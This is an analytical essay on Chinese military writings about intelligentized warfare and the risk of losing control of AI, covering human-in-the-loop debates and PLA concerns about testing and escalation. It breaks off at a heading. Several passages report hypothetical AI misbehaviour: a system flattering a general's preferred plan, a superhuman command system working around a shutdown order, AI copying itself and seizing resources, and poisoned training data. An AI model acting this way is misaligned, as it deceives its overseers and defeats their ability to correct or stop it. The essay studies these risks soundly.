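# Chinese military writings on intelligentized warfare and the risk of losing control of AI

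## What intelligentized warfare is, who writes about it, and what losing control means

Intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the kind of war that China's military expects to fight once artificial intelligence does much of the sensing, planning and shooting. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, has built up a large literature on the subject since 2016. Some forecasts of an AI race between the United States and China assume that the PLA would deploy AI without regard for whether anyone could control it. PLA officers, textbook editors and engineers have written about control for years, so readers can compare that assumption with what they wrote, though it is harder to judge how much their writings prove.

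### Engines, networks, AI

PLA theorists divide the history of war into stages and name each one after its weapons. PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body through which Xi Jinping commands the PLA. A contributor to PLA Daily (2019) wrote that a new "form of war" arrives only when equipment, the organization of forces and their way of fighting have all changed. The change in equipment comes first and is decisive, and the other two follow. The writer counted four forms so far: war with cold weapons, with firearms, with machines and with information technology. The writer did not yet count intelligentized war as a fifth, but saw current wars moving towards a higher stage of informatized war, in which intelligent features were becoming clearer.

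Mechanization means giving troops engines and armour, so that a brigade that used to march to battle rides there in armoured vehicles and fights from them. The PLA adopted that goal in the 1950s and added informatization at the end of the century, according to Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. Informatization means connecting forces, so that a missile battery can fire on a target found by a ship's radar somewhere else. Intelligentization leaves some of the judgment to software. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, reports that the PLA strategists it surveyed expect pilots in crewed "mothership" fighters to direct autonomous drones during an air battle.

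The stages overlap. When the leadership added intelligentization to the PLA's guidelines, it kept mechanization and informatization, and declared mechanization "basically accomplished". Wang Huaimin, a computer scientist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, argues in *Intrinsic logic of integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization* (2024) that the stages overlap because each produces the technology that overcomes its own limits. In his account, the machine age produced the computer, and the computer age produced AI. One limit of informatization is that networked sensors deliver far more data than a staff can read. Liang (2025), writing in a journal of Taiwan's army, likewise says the PLA first mechanized its units, then linked their information systems, and now wants AI to speed up its commanders' decisions.

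Most Chinese writers do not define intelligentized warfare. CNA (2021), an American research organization, read 52 articles that party, government and PLA outlets had published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers described intelligentized warfare as a new stage of war that rests on AI and autonomy and blends human and machine intelligence, but never explicitly defined it. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks the vagueness is deliberate. With such a loose term, people can present almost any project that includes software as serving the goal of intelligentized warfare.

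### What Xi told the party congress in 2017

Scholars disagree about when the leadership adopted the idea. Bresnick writes that Xi urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization in his report to the 19th Party Congress in 2017. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, writes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that the concept did not come up in 2017, and that Xi used the word three times at the next congress, in 2022.

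The Chinese text shows that Bresnick is right. The section on the armed forces in Xinhua's *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), a bilingual edition of the report, contains the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The official English translation is "speed up development of intelligent military". The word "intelligentization" doesn't appear in the English text, which may be how the mistake arose.

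The correction moves Xi's endorsement back five years, so the officers who theorized about AI in 2018 and 2019 were working out the details of a goal he had already set. He had not explained it beyond a nine-character phrase in a list of tasks, next to realistic combat training. In the same section, he gave the PLA until 2020 to basically finish mechanization and make major progress on informatization, so he called for the third stage before the first was complete.

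### Who writes, who approves, who reads

The report to a party congress outranks everything else in this literature. The general secretary delivers it for the Central Committee, and the whole party, including soldiers, has to study it. Defence white papers rank below it. The State Council Information Office publishes them for readers at home and abroad. They carry less weight inside the PLA than foreigners tend to suppose, because they have no legal force and do not direct its force planning, as Chang points out in an essay for the Center for International Maritime Security. Peter Mattis, in War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), calls them useful propaganda that has to contain some truth. He recommends them for learning about terminology and policy but warns against relying on them to judge what the PLA can do. The latest white paper dates from 2019. Both the reports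 and the white papers show what the leadership endorses, but they contain almost nothing about how an AI weapon should behave.

Teaching texts go deeper. The main one is the *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's chief research institute, and the National Defense University, its highest school for commanders, have produced six editions in four decades. Mattis says it matters because thirty-five researchers at the academy wrote it and cleared it with the relevant PLA departments, whereas *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book Western commentators often quote, was two colonels' own views. Analysts at CNA turned this distinction into a general test, which *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015) recommends. The test is whether a text has an editorial committee rather than a lone author, and whether it was coordinated across departments.

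These books are written first for officers at PLA schools. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy texts, describes the National Defense University's edition as an authoritative study reference for senior officers. *In Their Own Words*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, calls the 2020 edition a "capstone document" on current strategy. The institute used a translation engine for its English version, so an argument that depends on a single word needs to be checked against the Chinese text.

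The textbooks are dated. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, judges the academy's 2013 edition to be still the most authoritative, but its editors finished it before the PLA's debate on AI began. He finds that the 2020 edition mostly repeats earlier thinking, with new sections on technology and the security environment. PLA participants in an unofficial dialogue suggested to him that no further edition is coming. The standard text on how the PLA would fight a campaign, the *Science of Campaigns*, dates from 2006.

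So anyone who wants recent thinking on AI has to turn to a less authoritative source, PLA Daily. Its theory pages typically carry four articles every Tuesday and Thursday, according to Takagi, and officers and military academics sign them as individuals. The translator of one such article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), says that editors check the contents against military and party positions. The translator adds that most readers are serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, though the paper has also been on public distribution since 1987. An article there is an opinion that the editors were willing to show the troops, not an order to them.

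Military journals reach a smaller and more technical audience. The two that matter most for strategy, *China Military Science* and *Military Art*, come from the Academy of Military Science. A paper in either may well outweigh a routine newspaper column, so the ranking is only approximate here. Morris reports that the academy appears to have withdrawn *China Military Science* from public use. Bresnick's study gives a good idea of who writes for the other journals. He concentrated on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12; most of the others gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. He cautions that even the PLA authors may not know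 about the military's newest systems, or may not be allowed to discuss them.

Civilian scholars are the furthest from military command, and they are the ones foreigners meet. One example of their work is a glossary of military AI terms from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), whose own leadership approves its publications. The glossary was not entirely civilian work, however. The working group behind the first part, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024) ("interim results of research on AI terms"), included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two former researchers from the National Defense University.

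No source on this ladder is an official doctrine of intelligentized warfare. Bresnick notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war or on exactly how AI fits into them. The CMC did issue trial guidelines on joint operations in November 2020, and gave intelligent and unmanned weapons as part of its reason, but Morris reports that the full text is not public. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025) instead treats the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* as a decisive turn that writes AI into doctrine, which seems too strong. The book is valuable evidence of what the National Defense University teaches, but it does not set operational rules, such as who may approve a missile brigade's launches.

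### In, on and out of the loop

An anti-aircraft missile battery can operate with a human in the loop, on the loop, or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the software finds an incoming aircraft and proposes a shot, but the battery fires only if an officer approves. With a human on the loop, the battery fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the crew switches the battery on and takes no further part.

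These positions describe a person's formal role in the decision process, but not how carefully that person reviews each decision. An officer who approves forty proposals a minute is as much in the loop as one who studies every track.

Chinese official language about "human control" does not pick out one of the three. The members of the CISS group explain the idea as a final human confirmation at key points, such as verifying a target, locking on to it and launching the strike. That puts the human in the loop. But they add that the phrase they are explaining comes from scholars and is not an official military term. The Chinese government's own working paper of 2022 on autonomous weapons, which they reproduce, is more permissive. It lists five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon:

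- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it after launch;
- it kills regardless of conditions, place or target;
- it learns on the job, in ways that go beyond what humans predicted.

An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, complies with the laws of war and can be suspended by humans at any time. Read literally, the definition makes a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five traits, so a weapon with a working off switch doesn't qualify. A PLA officer can therefore sincerely insist on human control and still want weapons that choose their targets and fire while a person monitors them.

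### Four senses of *shikong*

The Chinese term for losing control, *shikong*, is too broad. Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, examines it in the second part of the Tsinghua glossary, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. In ordinary usage, he writes, control requires the ability to assess a thing clearly and accurately and to correct its course, and anything short of that is *shikong*. From this he concludes that control of an AI system is lost if either the system fails to pursue the objectives that humans intended or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

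He also suggests borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and organizes, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. If the tests were applied to AI systems, an officer who plans a drone swarm's mission but lets the swarm choose its targets would have overall control but not effective control.

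Chinese military writers use *shikong*, or describe the thing without the word, in four senses.

Writers who warn of losing control may mean losing control of a weapon, such as a drone that is sent to hunt radars but attacks an ambulance's radio instead. Takagi found PLA Daily contributors who worried about unmanned weapons acting against their operators' intentions, and one who wanted flaws prevented during design and manufacturing. Li's entry describes a closely related idea, "behavioural loss of control", in which an AI agent leaves its set course because its objective was badly specified, its resources were badly managed or its behaviour drifted, with unpredictable physical results.

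When Chinese military writers refer to losing control, they may mean a crisis in which, for example, two navies' automated defences react to each other in the Taiwan Strait and both sides fire before either government has met. PLA Daily writers in Takagi's survey feared that military operations would outpace political leaders in this way. Every machine may be doing what its makers intended, and each navy may be able to switch off its own, but neither controls the interaction between them. Li's definition does not obviously cover this case, so a reader who relied on it to interpret the PLA literature would miss much of what that literature says about escalation.

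The third sense of losing control concerns human command. For example, a general might ask an AI system whether to land troops at dawn, and the system, which has learned to please its users, gives him reasons for the plan he already preferred. He is still in the loop and signs the order. The South China Morning Post reported that a 2026 PLA Daily article carried a warning about this kind of flattery, or "sycophancy". Whether Li's second half covers this case depends on how strictly one reads the word "effectively".

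In the last sense of losing control, an AI becomes more capable than its overseers. For example, a command system that plans better than the general staff could work around an order to shut it down, and no one on the staff could stop it. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University asked in their PLA Daily article whether humans could still supervise and control an AI that surpassed them. For this sense, Li refers to a civilian policy document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It does not rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

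(Li records one more usage, in which terrorists get hold of knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons through AI. That is a worry about misuse, and it belongs with proliferation.)

The different senses of "losing control" should be treated separately because they have different remedies. Better testing makes a drone more likely to follow orders, but it doesn't help with a crisis that moves too fast. Also, an officer's warning about stray drones isn't evidence that he has considered superhuman AI.

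### What open writings can prove

If a colonel writes in PLA Daily that a human must always make the decision to fire, his article shows that the idea was circulating by that date and that the editors saw no harm in soldiers reading it. That disproves any claim that the PLA has never heard of the problem, but predicting what the PLA will do from such an article is much harder.

Censorship is one reason. Chinese experts can damage their careers by criticizing the PLA openly, so Bresnick treats a recommendation that China develop some technology as evidence that the PLA lacks it. This inference is sensible, but it is still a guess. The PLA cut off outside access to its navy and air force newspapers several years ago, and in February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules against posting undisclosed military information online, including information about weapons tests and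 exercises. If nobody writes about a certain risk, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the PLA worries about it, and weaker since 2025, because the people who do worry may now write only for readers with access to classified material.

Some texts are also meant for foreigners. A government that thinks it trails in a technology has an interest in calling for restraint, and this may influence its diplomats' papers on autonomous weapons. Bresnick argues that people writing in Chinese for other Chinese specialists are unlikely to mislead on purpose. This is convincing for a paper on underwater sensors, but less convincing for PLA Daily, which the whole world can read. Still, PLA Daily is written for the troops, so it is unlikely to bluff about who may fire, because that would mislead the PLA's own officers first.

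PLA authors also borrow from foreign sources. Takagi observes that the dangers they list resemble those in American articles. Rong and Hu draw on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and wargame research that they credit to Cornell University. A borrowed concern is little evidence of what the PLA has seen in its own trials, although the editors still chose to print it. Shared sources can also lead to different conclusions. An early essay in The Strategy Bridge, *数字化* ("digitization"), argued that PLA thinking on the use of AI could diverge from American thinking because the PLA studies war through its own "military science", which makes heavy use of simulation and wargames.

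Beliefs are the hardest to observe. McReynolds warns in *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* that what one PLA author writes may not reflect the institution's stance. Official texts, in turn, may not reflect what officers believe, since a committee can approve a paragraph on human responsibility that half the officers who memorize it think naive. Morris calls doctrinal texts guideposts to behaviour but says they do not predict it. He still wants more of them, because he has seen colleagues play China without them in several American wargames. Those colleagues proposed attacks on Japanese or Philippine civilians early in the conflict, and even pre-emptive nuclear strikes on American targets, although the PLA's texts and record pointed to a much more calculated approach to escalation.

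## 2016 to 2019: AlphaGo and the first Chinese theories of AI-led war

The PLA had a definition of AI weapons before it had a theory of AI-led war. Its official dictionary of 2011 defined them as weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, according to Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*. In January 2016 Pang Hongliang, who published a book on intelligentized warfare two years later, announced in PLA Daily that an "intelligentization military revolution" was beginning. Six weeks later AlphaGo gave PLA strategists a reason to think that AI might be able to do the work of commanders as well as operate weapons.

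### A board game and a command post

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. The game has too many possible sequences of moves for any computer to check them all, so strong players rely on a trained sense of which positions are promising. AlphaGo learned to estimate this, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself.

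Kania (2017) reports in *Battlefield Singularity* that the AlphaGo match led to high-level PLA seminars. The journal *China Military Science* published a summary of one workshop less than three weeks after the last game. A Chinese commentary that Kania quotes compares the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. If the comparison holds, a machine that can out-plan the best player might also out-plan an enemy's command staff.

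The PLA usually studies other countries' wars, and Kania finds it striking that a game influenced it so much. But the PLA has little recent combat experience and relies on wargames instead, so its strategists probably gave more weight to a contest with fixed rules and a clear winner than an army that had recently fought a war would.

AlphaGo's success wasn't very good evidence of what AI could do in war. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games for almost nothing. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan's (2021) survey for CNA, cites two Chinese writers who objected that a commander has to deal with incomplete information and contradictory intelligence, and a Go program doesn't.

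The objection did not reduce official interest. The CMC's Joint Staff Department called on the PLA to use AI's "tremendous potential" in command, planning and decision support. In developing their theory of machine-assisted command, PLA authors drew on AlphaGo and on Deep Green, an American military research project of the mid-2000s meant to generate plans for a commander and predict the outcome of each.

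### When combat outruns the commander

Some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity" (*qidian*), the point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to follow. The AI would only need to be quicker than a general, not wiser, so this idea is different from the fear of an AI that surpasses its overseers.

A made-up example shows why the idea threatens human control. A missile that flies one kilometre per second appears on a ship's radar thirty kilometres away, so the crew has thirty seconds to respond. If an officer must approve each shot and needs ten seconds to check each track, he can approve only three shots, and a salvo of eight missiles will probably hit the ship. The obvious solution is to let the system fire by itself while he watches. Kania reports that the PLA theorists came to the same conclusion, that commanders would keep ultimate authority "on the loop" but take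 no part in individual decisions.

An officer who supervises the software faces the same time limits. If it fires half a second after it classifies a track, he cannot veto that shot. He can switch off the whole system, but probably only after its first mistake. Supervision was supposed to be the remedy, but it gets weaker as combat gets faster.

Kania notes that air defence and missile defence at sea already rely heavily on automation, and the argument that combat will become too fast for human decisions is persuasive there. It is much less convincing for larger decisions. An invasion fleet needs weeks to assemble and hours to cross the Taiwan Strait, so nobody has to decide in milliseconds whether to send it.

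### Overtaking on the bend

The most senior enthusiast was Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned, in Kania's translation. He described AI as a chance for *wandao chaoche*, or overtaking on a bend. The PLA had fallen behind the United States in the information technology of the 1990s and 2000s, and Liu thought the arrival of AI gave it a chance to get ahead.

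This is a reason to hurry, and an army that hurries may test too little, as American officials later accused the PLA of doing. Liu was impatient to acquire AI, but that does not mean he wanted to remove officers. He expected the highest form of intelligence in the future to be a hybrid of human and machine.

Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further in PLA Daily in January 2019, predicting three kinds of "intelligentized decision," according to Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In the simplest, people would make the judgments requiring creativity while machines processed the data. In the second, a "cloud brain" would connect scattered units, pool their information and reconfigure the network after a cyberattack. In the third, AI would make strategic decisions without human involvement,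 if neural networks advanced far enough.

According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Li cited AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol to support that last step and concluded that such systems would take people "out of the loop". He argued that machines now support human decisions, but that at some point humans would support machine decisions. Although the article was a conditional forecast about technology that did not exist, PLA Daily's editors were willing to print it, and anyone who fears an unsupervised Chinese military AI could quote it.

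### Fifty-two articles

Pollpeter and Kerrigan give the best idea of how common such views were. They searched six Chinese outlets for articles published from the day of Xi's 2017 congress report onward that used the terms "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", and coded the 52 they found by theme. PLA Daily supplied 69% of the articles, and writers from the Academy of Military Science produced more than a quarter. The search terms probably favoured supporters of the concept, since an officer who thought it was empty had less reason to use its vocabulary.

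Most writers wanted humans to stay in command, especially of strategy. Some cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Others thought machines could master the science of war but not the art. A minority expected machines to replace humans over time because future combat would be too fast and complicated for people.

The two camps overlap more than this suggests. In their footnotes, Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite Li Minghai's article both for the view that machines cannot replace human creativity and for the view that machines will push humans out of the loop. They also cite articles by Chai Shan, He Lei and Dong Jianmin on both sides. An author can hold both views if he thinks that humans will choose the aims of a war and machines will fight it. In that case, we can learn little about who would approve a shot by counting the authors who praise the human role. A PLA author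 also takes no risk in writing that people are decisive in war, because he was taught this as a cadet.

They stressed speed most. Some expected AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. They also hoped that swarms of cheap drones would exhaust expensive defences, that unmanned craft would lie in wait in the deep sea or in space, and that weaker armies could beat stronger ones. Several thought AI would make it easier to strike first, and one author called striking first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war.

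Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how such first strikes might escalate. This is the most worrying gap in the sample, because an army that expects to win by firing first has to consider how an enemy with the same expectation will act. Some authors worried that cheap robots would make war more likely by making it less expensive and less deadly. A few thought instead that AI would make war so destructive that states would restrain it.

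These writers were more open about technical faults. They wrote that an enemy could attack the power supply, networks or command centres on which AI depends, or feed it corrupted data. Two considered deep learning systems "extremely vulnerable to attacks" because nobody can fully interpret them. Others pointed out that AI performs badly against weapons or tactics it has not encountered before. After 2020, engineers wrote in more depth about these risks of losing control of a weapon.

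### The early objections

Kania noticed "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI in the PLA in 2017, but also found writers who insisted that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should use it only where it met a real need. Over the next two years the objections became more specific. In July 2018 Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang wrote in a Chinese social science newspaper that autonomous weapons might fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and that their operators might come to treat killing as a video game. Eleven of the 52 articles in the CNA survey raised ethical problems of this kind.

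In January 2018, Chen Cong asked who is to blame when an AI weapon does something unlawful. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, his answer depended on how much humans take part. If AI only supplies a commander with data and predictions, the commander is responsible. If humans make the decisions in a joint human-machine system, they are responsible for human error. But if an air defence system has to react so fast that humans are no longer involved, its developer is responsible. This is a problem for an army that wants a human officer to answer for every decision, because the officer who switched on the system is not held responsible when he has the least control over it.

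In October 2019 two articles proposed firmer limits on military AI. One, in the party journal *Qiushi*, argued that commanders at every level must personally decide to begin operations and issue the orders, and that total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race". In the other, in PLA Daily, Yuan Yi called for a major power to be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. He did not say which country, and China did not make such a promise. Still, his proposal for unilateral restraint appeared in the CMC's own newspaper, nine months after it published Li Minghai's forecast.

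### Which decisions go to the machine

Iida considers joint human-machine decision-making the prevailing idea, a position between Li's forecast and the *Qiushi* article. Xu Chunlei and his co-authors wrote in PLA Daily that a "command brain" becomes an extension of the human brain and takes part in decisions, whereas earlier systems only informed them. Dong Jianmin even wanted software that would prompt commanders to decide, because a commander who relied on his own senses would be too late.

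The most precise division of labour came from Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Science, in PLA Daily in April 2019. They distinguished three levels of command:

| Level | What AI may decide | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Which targets to attack and when to fire, especially in air, missile and network defence | Direct command when an operation is politically sensitive, has special objectives or takes place in a complex environment |
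| Campaign | Part of the planning, assignment of tasks, choice of targets and allocation of resources | The rest of these decisions |
| Strategy | Nothing; AI only assists | Personnel, when to start and end combat, weapons that can cause mass casualties, and the final decision, however good AI becomes |

The scheme allows AI to fire at the lowest level, where most firing happens. Yuan Yun and his colleagues also insisted on human authority, but they meant authority over the war as a whole. Their scheme conflicts with the definition of "human control" later given by a Tsinghua group, which required a final human confirmation before launch.

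The weak point is that a tactical decision can have strategic consequences. If a destroyer under automatic control shoots down an aircraft over the Taiwan Strait, the action is tactical, but it may start a war, and the decision to start a war is reserved for humans. The exception for politically sensitive operations should cover this case, but only if someone recognizes the sensitivity beforehand and switches the ship back to manual control, which may not happen in a fast-moving crisis.

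Iida stresses that the authors had reached no consensus. They disagreed, for example, about whether intelligentized war breaks with informatized war or continues it, and Iida traces this dispute to different guesses about how fast AI would improve. None of them expected AI to have only a minor effect on war.

### Speed and the party

The PLA's leaders had another reason to hesitate. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and its commanders tend to keep decisions at the top. Some have used modern communications for "skip-echelon command", bypassing intermediate officers to direct small units themselves. Kania saw that leaders who distrust their subordinates might prefer a machine that does what headquarters programmed it to do, or might trust a machine even less. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent had to withdraw two chatbots after they produced replies calling the party corrupt and incompetent,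 which probably added to doubts about letting software control weapons.

In 2017 Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the American military to take humans out of the loop, although she didn't expect it to move to full autonomy soon. By 2020 she saw no clear evidence that it was more inclined than other militaries to remove humans from decisions. She expected it to keep them in or on the loop in the near term, partly because the technology was not good enough to do without them. She thought it all but certain that Xi Jinping would stay in the loop for nuclear weapons and other strategic decisions.

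The later judgment is better supported, but party control protects against some dangers more than others. A leadership that fears losing "absolute command" will not let software decide to go to war, though it has less reason to object to software shooting down an incoming missile.

### What the 2019 white paper settled

In July 2019 the government stated in its defence white paper that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". It also warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap, the same fear that lay behind Liu's talk of overtaking. In its 2015 white paper on strategy, the government had told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars". The 2019 paper showed that the government, and not only theorists, took intelligentized warfare seriously, but "on the horizon" placed it in the future, and informatized war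 remained the official basis for planning.

Little else was settled. PLA writers still used three different Chinese expressions for joint human-machine decisions, which Iida takes as a sign that they had not agreed on the idea. At the United Nations in April 2018, Chinese diplomats proposed banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they defined these weapons in much the same five-part way as China did in 2022. As Kania points out, no military seems to want a weapon that it cannot switch off, so the ban would have restricted the PLA very little.

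By April 2020, the CMC had not released an AI strategy, and the PLA had not released a public policy on testing AI weapons. Kania also found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met its own 2011 dictionary definition. The cloud brain and the battlefield singularity were therefore theories about equipment that outsiders could not show existed. In October 2025, Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, still found it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA had integrated AI into its forces.

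## 2020 to 2022: doubts about unreliable systems, escalation and autonomous weapons

In August 2020 the National Defense University released a revised edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, its textbook for senior officers, only three years after the previous revision. The editors wrote in a postscript, translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, that they wanted the book to "better adapt to the major trend" towards intelligentized war and to cover the recent reforms of the PLA. Over the next two years, engineers and officers writing in Chinese journals doubted whether the PLA could make AI work, and whether anyone could control a crisis in which both sides used it.

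### The textbook's idea of control

In Mayer's reading, the textbook treats AI as a way to speed up centralized command, not as a reason to delegate. A theatre headquarters could, on this reading, use software that combines reports from every ship to directly control a single frigate. Human control then means that senior commanders, under the party, control what the forces below them do, but this does not settle whether the frigate's crew must approve each missile.

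Mayer also claims that the PLA accepts fewer ethical and legal limits than Western militaries do. He says it treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most mental work, as an extension of intelligentization rather than an ethical problem. For the claim about AGI, he cites a Chinese journal article from 2024, which can't show what the textbook's editors thought in 2020. For the claim about limits, he relies partly on Kania, who by 2020 had found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to remove humans from decisions.

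The editors gave a prominent place to controlling escalation. Bresnick (2024) explains the thinking behind this in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*. PLA theorists hold that a crisis creates opportunities for a government that manages it well, and according to official guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help achieve political aims. A navy might, for example, send more ships to a disputed reef each day until the other government offers talks, and then withdraw them. This only works if leaders can stop the escalation when they choose. Chinese strategists seemed fairly confident that leaders could do this in a conventional war, but less confident about a nuclear one. They had developed most of this theory before anyone had to consider AI.

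### How Bresnick chose his articles

For his study of obstacles to military AI, Bresnick searched China's main database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022. He looked for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant articles in full, then focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote about a third of those, and the most common affiliation was the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

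Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and a search for "strategic stability" also tends to find people who worry about it. The method is therefore good for identifying doubts, but not for measuring how common they are in the PLA.

The authors expected military AI to improve reconnaissance, targeting and joint operations, and one of them described the benefit of combining new technologies with weapons as "1+1>2". Most thought the United States was ahead. Xue Ying and Fang Chao, at a Tsinghua University laboratory, wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an exaggeration. Their complaints therefore often include a request for more research, and only occasionally a call for restraint.

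### Gunnery records on paper

In 2020, Qian Guixin and Sheng Da of the Dalian Naval Academy wrote about using AI in naval gunnery. According to Bresnick, they reported that people in the PLA still write some military data on paper and seldom digitize it. This introduces errors and keeps other units from using the data to train their own systems. A program that corrects a gun's aim, for instance, would have to learn from records of range, wind and where each shell landed. If a sailor miscopies the wind speed, the program learns the wrong correction. Qian and Sheng proposed bringing in commercial firms that specialize in processing data.

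In 2022, Li Boxia and three co-authors described a shortage of combat data that better record-keeping would not solve. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, its exercises are smaller and less intense than combat, and simulations are slow and expensive. Even a war might not help much, because someone has to label the data before a model can learn from it. In the confusion of battle, there may be nobody who knows whether a burning vehicle recorded by a camera was a tank or a decoy. They recommended methods that need few labelled examples.

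This argument is convincing because it depends on the PLA's history, not on the state of its software, but it probably overstates China's disadvantage. Although the United States has far more recent combat experience, most of it comes from fighting insurgents and would not help much in training a model for a naval war in the Pacific.

PLA-affiliated authors in the journal *Foreign Affairs Review* worried about enemies tampering with data. They cited a 2011 cyberattack that affected American Predator and Reaper drones at an air base in Nevada. They reasoned that if the most advanced military could not keep intruders out, no military was safe. Other authors added that an enemy could contaminate a system's training data, and that more data is harder to protect. Qian and Sheng wanted data to circulate more easily, but every unit that receives it is another place where an intruder can alter it.

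### Weapons that lose contact

Drones need a link to their operators, and several authors thought the PLA's links were too slow and too easy to jam. Drones produce more video than the links can carry. Drones in a swarm also have to exchange data with each other constantly, which is harder than sending orders to one aircraft. Long-range links are difficult or impossible to establish under water.

Some authors wanted better networks, using 5G or systems that reorganize themselves when the enemy shoots down some of the drones. Others wanted more autonomous drones that would depend less on the link. Greater autonomy reduces human control, because an underwater drone that cannot contact its base has to decide for itself whether the vessel above it is a warship. The same journals published engineers worried about jamming, who would want to allow this, and colleagues worried about the drone's judgment,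 who would not.

Many authors also complained about missing technical standards. The PLA wants its sensors, networks and weapons to work as one system that can paralyse an opponent's, as a 2020 essay in War on the Rocks explained. That requires a drone from one manufacturer to send target data to another manufacturer's missile in a format the missile can use. But developers were working in "scattered and chaotic conditions", according to one article in Bresnick's study, and uncrewed boats and submarines lacked robust standards. Some authors noted that the US military had the same difficulty and had postponed expanding its uncrewed forces until its systems worked together.

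Testing was the hardest problem. Nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, jamming or the presence of civilians, make 1,024 combinations, and an enemy will look for one that the testers missed. The writers added that tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA had no agreed standards for them. Some wanted every manufacturer to test its own part before assembly and the whole system to be tested afterwards, because a drone that flies well alone may still behave badly in a swarm.

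### Missing the target and hitting the wrong one

An AI weapon can fail to do its job or cause unintended harm. For example, an anti-ship missile that uses image recognition might be fooled by a decoy and fall into the sea, or it might mistake a ferry for a warship and kill the passengers. Poor image recognition causes both outcomes, but they give a commander different reasons to keep a human involved. A commander who fears only a miss can drop the human check once the software identifies ships better than his officers do. One who also fears hitting a ferry may keep the check even then, because one such mistake could start a war.

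Most of what the authors wrote about paper records, bandwidth and standards reflects a fear that AI systems will fail to work. Their concerns about explainability, meaning whether people can find out why a system made a recommendation, reflect both that fear and the fear of losing control. Soldiers may ignore advice they don't understand, which makes the system useless, or they may follow it and carry out an attack based on an error nobody could detect.

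Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting (2022) argued that AI could not make value judgments or tell combatants from civilians. Du Jin, writing the same year about crimes involving AI weapons, wanted to restrict their deployment because humans might not be able to control them fully. Bresnick points out that such misgivings contradict some American accounts of Chinese views on military AI.

These writings contradict the claim that Chinese experts ignore the risks, but they are weaker evidence of restraint. Bresnick cites one article that explicitly urges caution in applying military AI, and says there is "at least one". The writers he surveyed generally favoured developing the weapons they worried about, and the PLA was meanwhile buying AI for navigation and target recognition. Their concerns are also hard to translate, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Bresnick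 had to choose between them from the context. A writer who calls a system insufficiently *anquan* may be worried about hackers rather than accidents.

### From a false alarm to a first strike

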